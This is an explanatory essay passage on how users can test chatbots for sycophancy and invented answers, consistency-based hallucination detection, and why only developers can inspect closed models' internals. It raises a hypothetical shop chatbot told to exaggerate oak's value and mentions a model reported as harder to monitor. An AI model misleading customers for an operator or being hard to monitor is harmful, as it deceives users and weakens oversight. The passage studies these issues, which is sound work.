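An ordinary user can see a chatbot's answers and, in some products, a version of its reasoning, which may be only a summary, but she can also test it. The woman shopping for a table could tell the chatbot in one conversation that she loves oak and in a new one that she loves pine. If it recommends whichever wood she says she loves, she learns nothing about tables from the recommendation. She should turn off any memory feature first and repeat each version a few times, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

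An AI's answers may be invented if they change from one conversation to the next, so comparing repeated answers can help detect inventions even without access to the model's internals. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method of this kind, which uses 15 sampled answers, on models including GPT-4o-mini. It was usually among the best of the methods compared. But consistency is poor evidence of honesty. If a shop has told its chatbot to exaggerate the value of oak, the chatbot may do so every time, and a customer can't remove that instruction to see how the answers change.

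The shop can, because it wrote the instructions, but it probably can't see the activity inside a model that it rents from a developer. Anyone with the technical skill can examine models whose weights are public, and Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens and an online demonstration on such models. With a closed model like Claude or Astra, only the developer and any outsiders it lets in can read the full reasoning, measure the activations and switch patterns off.

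Users of closed models therefore depend on what the developer reports, and developers benefit when their models look trustworthy. OpenAI's statement that Astra is harder to monitor is easier to believe than its statement that Astra is better aligned, because the first goes against OpenAI's interest.
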